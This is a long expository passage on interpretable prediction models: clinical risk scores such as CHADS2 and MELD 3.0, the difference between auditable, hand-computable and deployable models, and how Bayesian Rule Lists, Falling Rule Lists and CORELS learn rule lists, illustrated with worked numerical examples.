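# Interpretable rule lists and sparse scoring models, and why transparency does not make them deployable

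## Rule lists, risk scores and what it takes to use them

Rule lists and risk scores are prediction models small enough to print on an index card. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules, in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. A risk score is a sum of a few whole-number points, and each total corresponds to a risk. Both use facts about a person to predict outcomes such as a stroke or a death after surgery. Many modern prediction models do this with thousands or millions of numbers, too many for anyone to follow. Researchers therefore use short models as baselines, because there is little reason to accept an opaque model that predicts no better than a list of five rules. Doctors have worked with hand-computed scores for decades, and their experience shows that people can read a model in full and still be unable to use it.

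### CHADS2, a risk score for stroke

Atrial fibrillation is a common heart rhythm disorder. Saito, Tateishi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, cite a four- to fivefold increase in the risk of ischaemic stroke (stroke caused by a blocked artery) in people who have it. Anticoagulant drugs lower that risk but make bleeding more likely, so a doctor needs to estimate the stroke risk before prescribing them.

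CHADS2, which dates from 2001, makes that estimate from five facts about the patient, which its name abbreviates. Congestive heart failure, hypertension (high blood pressure), age of 75 or over and diabetes add one point each, and an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") adds two. For example, a hypothetical 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, hypertension and diabetes, but no heart failure or earlier stroke, gets one point each for age, hypertension and diabetes, for a total of 3. The table below gives the stroke rate for each total per 100 patient-years (100 patients followed for one year, or the equivalent).

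| CHADS2 total | Strokes per 100 patient-years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.2–3.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.0–3.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.1–5.1 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 4.6–7.3 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 6.3–11.1 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 8.2–17.5 |
| 6 | 18.2 | 10.5–27.4 |

Her rate is 5.9. Had she suffered a mini-stroke last year, her total would be 5 and her rate 12.5.

These figures come from *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (2001), which introduced the score. The study followed 1,733 Americans aged 65 to 95 who had atrial fibrillation and had left hospital without a prescription for the anticoagulant warfarin. Ninety-four of them returned to hospital with an ischaemic stroke. The intervals grow so wide at the top of the table because these few strokes are spread over seven totals.

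The points depend less on calculation than the rates do. The researchers merged two older schemes, both of which drew on trial patients who were not taking anticoagulants, according to the Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*. *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) lists CHADS2 among several popular medical scores whose makers chose items and points by rules of thumb. The total also doesn't determine the treatment, because someone still has to decide how much stroke risk justifies a given risk of bleeding.

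### The same kind of decision as a rule list

Letham and colleagues illustrate the rule list with data on the passengers and crew of the Titanic. The data set records each person's sex, whether they were an adult or a child, and whether they were in first, second or third class or the crew. The list they learned from it predicts survival in four lines.

| Line | Condition | Probability of survival | 95% credible interval |
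|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | if male and adult | 21% | 19–23% |
| 2 | else if in third class | 44% | 38–51% |
| 3 | else if in first class | 96% | 92–99% |
| 4 | else | 88% | 82–94% |

The "if" part of a rule is its antecedent, a condition that is true or false of each person. The antecedent in line 1 requires two conditions to hold. Line 4 is the default rule, which covers everyone not captured by an earlier rule. The credible interval is the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true probability, given the model's assumptions.

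A reader starts at the top of the list and stops at the first line whose condition holds. A man travelling in first class meets the conditions of lines 1 and 3, but line 1 comes earlier, so his predicted chance is 21%. A girl in third class fails line 1 and stops at line 2, where her predicted chance is 44%. A woman in second class and a stewardess both reach the default rule, where their predicted chance is 88%.

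The meaning of each line after the first depends on the lines above it, because Letham and colleagues compute each probability only from people whom the earlier rules did not capture. The 44% in line 2 describes women and children in third class, since line 1 already covers the adult men. Moving line 2 to the top would require recalculating the percentages. By contrast, a doctor can add up the CHADS2 items in any order and get the same total.

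If-then rules were in use before anyone had good methods for learning them from data. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, among the first successful artificial intelligence programs, stored knowledge as rules of this form. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, then defined an ordered list of rules mathematically as a sequence of pairs (f1, v1), …, (fr, vr), in which each f is a test, each v is 0 or 1, and the last test is always true. The prediction for a case is the v paired with the first test the case passes. Rivest thought of such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, with the exceptions listed first.

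Rivest's learning algorithm is greedy, meaning that it fixes one rule at a time and never revises it. At each step it finds a test whose matching examples all have the same outcome, adds that test to the list, deletes those examples and repeats on the rest. Rivest proved that, for tests up to a fixed size, this finds a list that agrees with every example whenever one exists. Such a list seldom exists for medical records, because two patients with identical entries can have different outcomes, and Rivest left open how to handle erroneous examples. The decision-tree learners CART and C5.0 are also greedy. They build a branching diagram of questions from the top down and prune it afterwards, so a poor first question can make all the later ones less useful. Later methods, such as CORELS and Bayesian Rule Lists, which produced the Titanic list, compare whole lists instead.

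### Terms for judging a prediction

The training data are the past cases from which a method learns a model. A model overfits when it captures chance patterns in those cases that will not recur in new ones. Rivest gives the extreme example of a list with one rule for every training case, which matches the data perfectly but is as long as the data. To discourage overfitting, many learning methods penalize model size, so an extra rule or input stays only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds.

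A common measure of a model's quality is the AUC, which medical papers often call the c statistic. It is the probability that the model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CHADS2 reached 0.82 in its first study, but 0.721 when Letham and colleagues applied it to 12,586 patients of Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes. The points were the same in both studies, but the patients and records were different, so an AUC describes a model's performance in the population where it was measured.

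A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, since doubling every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. EuroSCORE, a European score for the risk of dying after heart surgery, started with a respectable c statistic of 0.79. Saito and colleagues describe how surgery then improved while the score did not change, so it came to overestimate deaths, especially in high-risk patients.

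### Reading a model, working it out and relying on it

People who call a model transparent or interpretable may mean any of three things. A model is auditable if a person can inspect the whole decision procedure and check or contest each part. It is manually executable if its intended user can get from the available facts to the output without software. It is deployable if it can be used reliably in a given setting, with that setting's inputs, workflow, validation and upkeep.

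The successors of CHADS2 show what an audit can achieve. CHA2DS2-VASc, proposed in 2010 because CHADS2 left too many patients in an intermediate category, added vascular disease, age from 65 to 74 and female sex. The 2024 European guidelines removed the item for sex, while the 2023 American guidelines recommend the version that includes it. Jalli, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Venous thromboembolisms and stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation* that the American guidelines count an earlier clot in the lung under the two-point stroke item, and the European ones do not. A man of 60 with atrial fibrillation, such a clot and no other risk factor therefore has 2 points in the United States and 0 in Europe.

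Jalli and colleagues could test this item because it is visible in the score. Among 271,500 Finnish patients, those with an earlier lung clot had strokes at 1.01 times the rate of the others after adjustment for age, illnesses and treatment, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.13. That is good evidence against giving an earlier lung clot two points as a predictor of stroke. The researchers could identify the item by reading the score, but they needed a national registry to test it.

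A model can be fully open to inspection and still defeat anyone who tries to work it out by hand. MELD 3.0, a score for people with advanced liver disease, is a good example. The University of Washington's *Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) 3.0 for ages 12 and older*, an online calculator, includes the whole formula. With F equal to 1 for women and 0 for men, and B, C and A for the blood levels of bilirubin, creatinine and albumin, it reads:

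MELD 3.0 = 1.33 F + 4.56 ln B + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln B + 9.09 ln INR + 11.14 ln C + 1.85 (3.5 − A) − 1.83 (3.5 − A) ln C + 6

INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a woman has a bilirubin of 3.0, a sodium of 131, an INR of 1.6, a creatinine of 1.4 and an albumin of 2.8, in the usual American units. Her terms add up to 24.6, which rounds to 25, and a second formula, with an exponential inside a power, converts that score into a 90-day survival of about 88%. Each step is open to challenge, including the 1.33 points added for women, which come from a revision that the OPTN, the American organ transplant network, proposed to reduce a disparity between the sexes. But few clinicians could work out the logarithm of 1.6 at a bedside.

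Logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, raises the same difficulty. The user multiplies each input by a decimal weight, adds the products to get a sum s, and computes 1/(1 + e^−s) to get a probability.

The American transplant system adopted MELD 3.0 in 2023, according to *From MASLD to MELD 3.0*, and uses it to rank candidates for a liver. Computers calculate the score, so people don't always need to be able to work out a score by hand to use it. Hand calculation matters when the user has no computer available or no time to enter the data.

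Some scores are easy to add up but hard to audit. The Wells score for a clot in the lung gives substantial weight to whether the doctor thinks a clot is the most likely diagnosis. Saito and colleagues note that this item is subjective and that two doctors may answer it differently. Because the score records only the answer, a reader can't use it to check the doctor's reasoning.

Ease of calculation is also no evidence that a score works. Suppose the staff of one hospital give a point for each of three routine findings and notice that patients with two or more points often return within a month. Any nurse can apply that score and anyone can read it, but it may reflect only that hospital's patients in that year. The staff cannot know until somebody tests it on patients from another place or time, which is called external validation. Most models are first published without this test. Arshi,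 Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimate that nearly 250,000 articles developing such models had appeared by 2024. In a random sample of 109 articles that used regression, they found that only 14 included an external validation and only 37 presented the final model. Readers of the other 72 had no model to audit or use for calculations.

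Models already in use are not much better tested, so the fact that a model has been deployed is poor evidence that it was ready. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 models that clinics had put into practice and found external validation for 27% of them.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, also distinguish interpretability from deployability, but their definition of a deployable score requires that it can be calculated by hand. That is reasonable for the short bedside checklists they want to build. As a general requirement, it would exclude MELD 3.0, which is used where software is always available.

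### Simulatability

The best-known account of transparency is Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and suggests testing this by asking whether a person given the input data and the model's parameters could work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. On this view, no type of model is inherently transparent. A rule list with hundreds of rules, or a linear model with thousands of inputs, may be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, still uses simulatability to classify them and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

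Lipton also noted that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the amount of computation for a single prediction. A large decision tree can take an hour to read, although any one patient passes through only a few of its questions. Auditability depends mainly on total size, because an auditor also has to examine the branches that this patient never reaches. It also requires that each part make sense separately, a property Lipton calls decomposability. He warns that the weight for flu vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so a reader can see the weight and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

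Manual executability is closer to the computation for a single prediction, but it is a harder test than Lipton's, which assumes that the person already has the input data. A clinician starts with a patient, a chart and perhaps a laboratory result that has not arrived, and must turn these into inputs before calculating anything. Deployability is separate from simulatability. A person could step through every line of a score without learning how well calibrated it is in the next town, or whether patients fare better when doctors follow it. Even after 25 years of use of the CHADS2 family, Saito and colleagues report that nobody has tested whether score-based anticoagulation improves outcomes compared with care without a score.

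In practice, we therefore need to know which obstacles transparency removes, and which remain, when a readable model is used to get from a patient's raw data to a decision.

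## How Bayesian Rule Lists are learned

In Bayesian Rule Lists (BRL), the method that produced the Titanic list, Letham and colleagues first use the training data to collect a large set of possible antecedents. Every ordered selection from this set is a candidate list, and its posterior probability depends on how well it fits the data and how short it is. They then sample lists with a high posterior probability and present one of them as the final model.

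### Collecting the antecedents

BRL needs yes-or-no features, such as "has diabetes" or "is over 60". The FP-Growth algorithm finds every combination of these features that occurs in at least a certain share of the records, called the minimum support, and doesn't exceed a maximum number of conditions. The user sets both limits. If enough patients have both diabetes and heart disease, "diabetes and heart disease" becomes an antecedent. Other mining algorithms would return the same antecedents, because they also list every combination within the limits.

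Mining makes the later search manageable, but it also limits what the list can contain. A very rare illness never becomes an antecedent, even if nearly everyone who has it later has a stroke. The mining in this study also combined only features that were present, so "no diabetes" could not appear in a rule unless someone had added it to the data as a separate feature.

A smaller set of candidate antecedents also reduces the risk of overfitting. Letham and colleagues cite an earlier proof by three of them about the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. The VC dimension of rule lists equals the number of candidate antecedents, and it is the same for a weighted sum of those antecedents. The researchers therefore expect the two kinds of model to generalize to new cases about equally well.

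### Weighing length against fit

The prior is the probability of a list before anyone looks at the outcomes. For a list with m rules, not counting the default rule, it is

P(list) = P(m) × [P(c₁) / q₁] × [P(c₂) / q₂] × … × [P(cₘ) / qₘ]

where cⱼ is the number of conditions in rule j and qⱼ is the number of unused antecedents of that size. The first factor is a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, truncated at the number A of mined antecedents:

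P(m) = (λ^m / m!) / (λ^0/0! + λ^1/1! + … + λ^A/A!)

The user sets λ to the length they expect a good list to have. The probability of each rule's size has the same form, but with a second setting, η, in place of λ and a sum over only the sizes still available. For example, if η is 1 and antecedents can have one or two conditions, a rule has one condition with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3.

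The likelihood measures how well the list separates people with different outcomes. Each line has its own unknown probability of, say, a stroke. BRL describes the uncertainty about it with a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters α work like imaginary patients added to each outcome. Letham and colleagues set every α to 1, which makes all stroke probabilities equally plausible at the outset. Averaging over these probabilities gives the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood. Up to a constant, each line of the list, including the default rule, contributes the factor

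Γ(s + α₁) Γ(f + α₀) / Γ(s + f + α₁ + α₀)

where s is the number of captured patients who had a stroke, f is the number who did not, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. With both α at 1, the factor is simply s! f! / (s + f + 1)!.

This factor is largest when everyone on a line has the same outcome. If a line captures two patients with a stroke and two without, its factor is 2! 2! / 5! = 1/30. Adding a rule that captures exactly the two stroke patients splits the four into two lines with one outcome each, and each line has a factor of 1/3. The product is 1/9, about 3.3 times the original factor.

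The posterior probability is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so the new rule must raise the likelihood by a larger factor than it lowers the prior. Suppose that λ is 3, the list grows from three rules to four, and the new rule is one of 500 unused antecedents with a single condition. The prior is then multiplied by 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/500, or 1/1000, and the extra rule isn't worth adding. With 20 patients of each kind instead of two, the same perfect split would multiply the likelihood by about 13 billion, and the longer list would have a much higher posterior probability.

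### Sampling lists and choosing one

Nobody can evaluate every list. A stock of 2,200 antecedents, about the number in the stroke experiment, allows roughly 10^20 different lists of six rules. Letham and colleagues therefore sample lists with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. It starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes one of three changes: moving a rule to another position, adding an antecedent from the stock, or removing a rule. The probability of accepting a change from list d to list d* is 1 or the following ratio, whichever is smaller:

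[P(d* | data) × Q(d | d*)] / [P(d | data) × Q(d* | d)]

Here P is the posterior probability and Q(d* | d) is the probability of proposing d* when the current list is d. The Q terms correct for asymmetry in the proposals. For example, with 2,200 antecedents in the stock, a six-rule list has 15,358 possible additions, but the resulting seven-rule list has only seven possible removals.

After enough steps, the algorithm visits each list roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. It sometimes accepts a less probable list, so it can recover from a poor early choice, which a greedy learner such as CART cannot do. Letham and colleagues ran the algorithm three times from different starting points, discarded the first half of each run and checked that the runs agreed.

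The list with the highest posterior probability may be much shorter than a typical sample, because there are so many more long lists than short ones that each long list has a very small prior probability. To choose a single list to print, Letham and colleagues therefore calculate the average number of rules in the sampled lists and the average number of conditions per rule. They keep the lists that match both averages, rounded up or down, and choose the most probable of these, which they call BRL-point. If the sampled lists averaged 6.3 rules, for instance, BRL-point would have six or seven.

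The risk printed on each line is the posterior mean, (s + α₁) / (s + f + α₁ + α₀). For example, if a rule captures 100 patients, 58 of whom had a stroke, and both α values are 1, the risk is (58 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 59/102, or 57.8%. The prior is equivalent to adding two patients, one with a stroke and one without, which hardly changes the risk here. For a rule that captured only two patients, both with a stroke, it would lower the risk from 100% to 75%. The credible interval comes from the same Dirichlet distribution and runs from about 48% to 67% for the 100 patients.

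Letham and colleagues first tried the method on problems with known answers. They generated outcomes from random five-rule lists, and the sampled lists came closer to the true one as the number of cases rose from 100 to 5,000. They also used finished tic-tac-toe boards, on which the X player can win in exactly eight ways. BRL found all eight and classified every test board correctly, while CART reached 90% accuracy and C5.0 94%. A decision tree can also represent the perfect solution, so these errors come from the greedy search. Both tests suit BRL, though, because a short rule list is the right answer in each.

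### The stroke experiment

For the main experiment, Letham and colleagues used the 12,586 Medicaid patients on whom they also tested CHADS2. They included everyone with a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and a year of records both before and after it, from a claims database of 11.1 million people. Of these patients, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke in the year after the diagnosis.

The features recorded whether each of 4,146 drugs and conditions appeared anywhere in the patient's earlier record. The researchers also included sex, and age with cut-offs at 50, 60, 70 and 80. They set λ to 3 and η to 1 to get a list about as complex as CHADS2. They mined antecedents of at most two conditions with a minimum support of 10%. For five-fold cross-validation, they divided the patients into five parts and tested a model on each part after learning it from the other four. Each round of mining produced about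 2,200 antecedents. One of the five resulting lists is shown below.

| Line | Condition | Stroke risk within a year | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | if hemiplegia and age over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| 2 | else if cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| 3 | else if transient ischaemic attack | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| 4 | else if blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
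| 5 | else if altered state of consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
| 6 | else if age 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| 7 | else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

Hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body, often after a severe stroke, and a cerebrovascular disorder indicates an earlier stroke. The first three lines therefore sort patients mainly by the severity of past strokes. The prior gave lists of six rules a probability of only about 5%, so the data strongly supported the extra rules.

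The 78-year-old woman with hypertension and diabetes, who had 3 points on CHADS2, matches none of the first six lines if her record contains none of the diagnoses in the list. She then reaches the default rule, which gives a risk of 8.7%. Her hypertension and diabetes make no difference. If she had had a mini-stroke last year, she would stop at line 3, with a risk of 23.8%, which is 2.7 times as high. On CHADS2, the same event multiplies her stroke rate by 2.1. The risk levels are harder to compare because the two models are based on different groups of patients.

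A reader can also spot a questionable case in the list. A 55-year-old with hemiplegia is too young for line 1. If the record has no separate entry for a cerebrovascular disorder or another listed diagnosis, this patient reaches line 6 and gets 4.6%, the lowest risk in the table. A doctor who noticed this could object to the rule if they had the patient's full diagnostic history.

Letham and colleagues compared BRL with both clinical scores and several standard learning methods. The table gives the average AUC over the five test parts and the computing time needed to learn each model.

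| Model | AUC | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| BRL, full posterior | 0.775 | 21.5 |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 698.6 |
| L1 logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.05 |
| BRL-point (single list) | 0.756 | 21.5 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 302.9 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 | none |
| CART | 0.704 | 12.6 |
| C5.0 | 0.704 | 2.6 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | 0.677 | none |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees (500 here). L1 logistic regression penalizes the size of the weights in a way that sets many of them to zero. A support vector machine separates the two outcomes with a boundary that may be highly curved.

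The single list clearly beat the two decision-tree learners, the only other methods compared that learned a readable model. It also beat CHADS2 by 0.035, which means it ranked three to four more pairs of patients correctly in every 100. This second comparison somewhat favours the list, because Letham and colleagues learned it from the same database that supplied the test patients, whereas the CHADS2 points came from elsewhere.

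Predictions from the full posterior, which average the risks from all the sampled lists, were better still. No single list accounts for these predictions, and Letham and colleagues acknowledge that this version "is no longer interpretable", although they suggest showing the user a few lists as example explanations. The single list's AUC was 0.019 lower, probably in part because a seven-line list can assign only seven different risks, which leaves many patients tied. L1 logistic regression also slightly outperformed the single list, after about three seconds of training.

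The list's advantage over CHADS2 was less certain in smaller groups. When the researchers repeated the experiment with only the 8,368 women, the list scored 0.747 and CHADS2 scored 0.717. With only the 4,218 men, the scores were 0.738 and 0.730, a gap much smaller than the variation between the five test parts. Using the full posterior instead of a single list raised the score for men by 0.040, to 0.778.

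The lists from the five rounds shared many antecedents, which suggests that BRL is more stable than decision trees, whose structure can change completely after small changes in the data. Letham and colleagues still expect most problems to have many lists of similar quality, and they recommend the full posterior to anyone who needs stable predictions, though it is harder to read than a single list.

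### Falling Rule Lists

The risks in the stroke list do not fall steadily from top to bottom. The rise from 15.8% on line 4 to 16.0% on line 5 is trivial, since the two intervals nearly coincide, but the rise from 4.6% to 8.7% at the end is real. A doctor looking for the patients at highest risk therefore cannot simply work down the list and stop. Wang and Rudin (2015), in *Falling Rule Lists*, solved this problem by requiring each line's risk to be no higher than that of the line above.

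They build the constraint into the model through the odds, which are the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence. The default rule has odds K. Each line above it multiplies the odds of the line below by a factor γ, and the prior allows only values of γ of at least 1, so the risk can never rise further down the list. For example, if K is 0.01 and the two factors above it are 5 and 2, the odds from the bottom up are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, which correspond to risks of 1.0%, 4.8% and 9.1%.

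Like BRL, Wang and Rudin's Falling Rule Lists method selects from mined antecedents and has a Poisson prior on list length. It searches for the most probable list using simulated annealing, which swaps, replaces, adds or removes rules at random. The search always accepts a better list, and accepts a worse one with a probability that shrinks the further it falls below the current list.

They tested the method with a large American hospital that wanted to predict which patients would return within 30 days. The data covered 7,944 patients with no history of readmission and included 33 features, such as chronic pain and difficult behaviour. Training on all the patients took 88 seconds and gave this list.

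| Line | Condition | Readmission risk | Patients captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | if bed sores and missed appointments | 33.25% | 770 |
| 2 | else if poor prognosis and needs maximum care | 28.42% | 278 |
| 3 | else if poor condition and missed appointments | 24.63% | 337 |
| 4 | else if bed sores | 19.81% | 308 |
| 5 | else if suicidal or violent thoughts and missed appointments | 18.21% | 291 |
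| 6 | else if needs maximum care | 13.84% | 477 |
| 7 | else if missed appointments | 6.00% | 1,127 |
| 8 | else if mood problems | 4.45% | 1,325 |
| 9 | else | 0.88% | 3,031 |

The first six lines cover 31% of the patients and, going by the printed risks, about 80% of the readmissions. A ward with limited staff could concentrate on these patients without reading the rest of the list. In five-fold cross-validation, the falling rule lists had an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for logistic regression, 0.79 for random forests and 0.52 for CART.

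The constraint lowered the score only slightly on this task, but it had a larger effect on others. On spam email, the falling list scored 0.91, while three opaque or less sparse methods scored 0.97. On breast cancer data, it scored 0.95 and the best alternatives scored 0.99.

In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of that accuracy. In a falling tree, as in a falling list, a high-risk group that leaves the path early must have a higher risk than any group further along it, but the tree may branch where a single path would predict badly. Their algorithm returns the whole Rashomon set, meaning all falling trees that perform nearly as well as the best one, so experts who dislike one tree can choose another. Earlier falling-list algorithms return one model per run, which makes revising it with doctors slow.

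Falling trees had a lower average error than falling lists on 18 of 21 datasets. For heart disease, the error was 19.0% for the trees and 27.2% for the lists, but people with the disease went through an average of 3.5 questions in the trees and 1.9 in the lists. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of branching because its lists had only one condition per line, while Wang and Rudin allow two.

### Searching faster

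The original BRL program took more than 20 minutes per round on the stroke data. Yang, Rudin and Seltzer (2017), in *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists*, kept the same prior and likelihood but made the search over 100 times faster. Most of the computation in BRL is finding which rule captures each patient. Yang and colleagues store each antecedent as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per patient, because a processor can compare long strings of bits quickly. When the algorithm changes a rule, it recalculates only that rule and the ones below it, because the rules above still capture the same patients.

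They also proved two bounds that rule out part of the search. The first limits the length of the most probable list. For example, with ten features, about 100 positive and 100 negative cases, and λ at 3, that list has at most about 36 rules. The second bound applies to prefixes, the first few rules of a list. If even the most favourable continuation of a prefix would have a lower posterior than a list already found, no list that starts with that prefix can be the best.

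In the tic-tac-toe data, a list might begin with two rules that only check whether O occupies certain squares. Its log posterior can't exceed −272.5, and the program had already found a list at −105.0. Yang and colleagues use this comparison to reject bad first rules, which sometimes makes the search ten times faster. Their program still moves through the remaining lists at random, so it doesn't prove that its final list is the best. CORELS uses bounds more systematically and does prove this.

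On a million census records with about 1,000 antecedents, the program took 45 minutes and CART took 33 minutes. With 50,000 records and 50,000 antecedents, it took two and a half hours, while CART took 84 seconds. Run times this long are tolerable for a model that a hospital might use for years.

Speed also makes it easier to learn lists that are too long to read comfortably. Yang and colleagues print a 19-line list that predicts whether an American earns over $50,000 a year. Line 6 gives married people with a bachelor's degree a probability of 65.5%. Line 15 gives husbands only 12.6%, but it applies only to those whom earlier lines haven't already removed. Those lines cover married people with any of five levels of education, from high school to graduate school, and the reader has to keep them all in mind to see who is left.

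### Neural and probabilistic rule learners since 2025

All of these list learners require someone to cut measurements such as age and blood pressure into bands before learning begins. *Neural Rule Lists* (Xu, Walter and Vreeken, 2025) introduced NeuRules, which learns the cut-offs, the rules and their order together. It uses gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which improves a model through many small adjustments. Gradient descent requires quantities that change smoothly, but an ordinary condition is either true or false.

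NeuRules therefore begins with soft conditions. A measurement x meets the condition "between a and b" to the degree

1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t))

where t is a temperature that falls during training. One list for heart disease contains the condition "45.5 < age < 66.4". A person of 64 would meet it to a degree of 0.92 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5. As t approaches zero, the condition becomes strictly true or false. Each rule also has a priority number, which training adjusts in a similar way, and sorting the rules by priority at the end gives an ordinary rule list.

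Xu and colleagues compared nine methods on 22 datasets, limiting each model to ten rules. They measured the F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. The average score was 0.79 for NeuRules, 0.77 for the neural list learner RL-Net and 0.73 for the scalable version of BRL. The BRL program did not finish within 24 hours on four datasets.

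The results varied a good deal between medical problems. NeuRules scored higher than BRL on heart disease (0.80 against 0.64) but lower on intensive-care data for Covid patients (0.57 against 0.64). Learning the cut-offs instead of fixing them beforehand raised the score by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. However, the learned cut-offs include ages such as 45.5 and 66.4, and the same measurement may have different cut-offs in different rules. NeuRules also requires the user to set the number of rules in advance, whereas in BRL the prior and the data determine it.

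*RCProb* (2026) extracts rules from a trained ensemble of decision trees and estimates the outcome probabilities for the cases each rule covers. An earlier version reported each rule's raw success rate in the training data. RCProb instead combines an estimate based on the rule's case counts with one based on its individual conditions, weighting them according to how many cases the rule covers. The first estimate resembles the one BRL makes using imaginary patients. However, the extracted rules approximate the predictions of an opaque ensemble, whereas a BRL list is itself the model.

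In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (November 2026), Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez questioned how much rule learners gain from gradient descent. They report that gradient-based rule learners often perform worse than classical ones. Most of the performance came from how a model weights its rules. Random rules with learned weights were more accurate than every published gradient-based rule learner they tested.

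Their own system, FLARE, gives each rule a score and adds the scores up instead of stopping at the first match. On 42 datasets it beat the other rule learners by 7.7 to 12.4 points on a 100-point F1 scale, far more than most list learners differ from one another. But its explanation of a single prediction is much longer. In their worked example, which predicts one person's income, the reader has to add up the contributions of several leading rules and 28 more that apply only slightly.

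## How CORELS finds a provably optimal rule list

Bayesian Rule Lists finds a good list but doesn't show whether a better one exists. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) examines or rules out every list that could be built from a given set of antecedents. A completed run produces a list and a proof that no other list built from those antecedents scores better on the training data. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues call this proof a certificate of optimality. They describe the method in full in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2018), which followed a shorter conference paper in 2017.

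A dispute over COMPAS motivated the work on CORELS. American courts use this commercial tool, whose formula is secret, to predict whether defendants will commit new crimes. Anyone who relies on it implicitly assumes that a readable model would be less accurate. A complete search can settle whether that is true, at least for lists made from the antecedents in the stock, whereas an incomplete search that finds no good short list may have missed one.

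### Errors plus a penalty for length

CORELS predicts yes or no instead of a probability. Each rule predicts whichever outcome is more common among the training cases it captures, and the default rule does the same for everyone left over. The program then looks for the list with the smallest value of

R = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The default rule doesn't count towards the number of rules. The λ here is a penalty, unlike the λ in Bayesian Rule Lists, which is an expected length. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule adds the same penalty as misclassifying 1% of the cases, so it is worth adding only if it reduces errors by more than that.

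### How a partial list limits every longer one

A person stops at the first rule that applies, so rules added at the bottom of a list can't change the prediction for anyone captured higher up. Any errors a prefix makes on the people it captures are therefore permanent. Further rules may add errors of their own, and each one adds a penalty. This gives a lower bound on R for every list that begins with the prefix:

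b = share of all cases that the prefix captures and misclassifies + λ × number of rules in the prefix

The bound leaves out the errors of the default rule, since later rules might correct all of them.

CORELS uses this bound in a branch-and-bound search. It records the best complete list so far and keeps a queue of prefixes to extend. If the bound of a prefix is no lower than the best R, CORELS discards the prefix and every list that begins with it. Otherwise it extends the prefix with each unused antecedent in turn and adds the longer prefixes to the queue. When the queue is empty, the best list recorded is provably optimal.

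Suppose there are 100 people, 40 of them positive, and λ is 0.02. The empty list predicts "no" for everyone and makes 40 errors, so R starts at 0.40. The table shows the results of trying three rules. Rule A captures 20 people, 18 of them positive. Rule B captures 50 people, 24 of them positive. Rule C, placed below A, captures 10 more people, 8 of them positive.

| Rules | Errors on captured people | Bound | Errors of the default rule | R |
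|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.40 |
| A | 2 | 0.04 | 22 | 0.26 |
| B | 24 | 0.26 | 16 | 0.42 |
| A, then C | 4 | 0.08 | 14 | 0.22 |

Rule A predicts "yes" and is wrong about two people, which gives a bound of 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. Predicting "no" for the remaining 80 people is wrong about the 22 positives among them, so the complete list has an R of 0.26, the best so far. Rule B predicts "no", because 26 of its 50 people are negative, and it is wrong about the other 24. Its bound is 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26. Even if later rules classified everyone else perfectly, a list starting with B could not beat the best list so far, so the program discards all such lists. With 100 antecedents and lists of up to five rules, this eliminates about 91 million lists. B may still appear later in a list, for instance after A, where it would capture different people.

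The program can often stop extending a prefix sooner, because any extension adds at least one more penalty of λ. If the prefix's bound plus λ already equals or exceeds the best R found so far, no extension of that prefix can improve on that R. Angelino and colleagues call this the lookahead bound.

### Limits on length, support and order

The penalty also limits how long the best list can be. In the example, the penalties for 14 rules add up to 0.28, which is more than the 0.26 that rule A achieves alone, so the best list has at most 13 rules. Once the program finds the list with A and C, the limit falls to 11.

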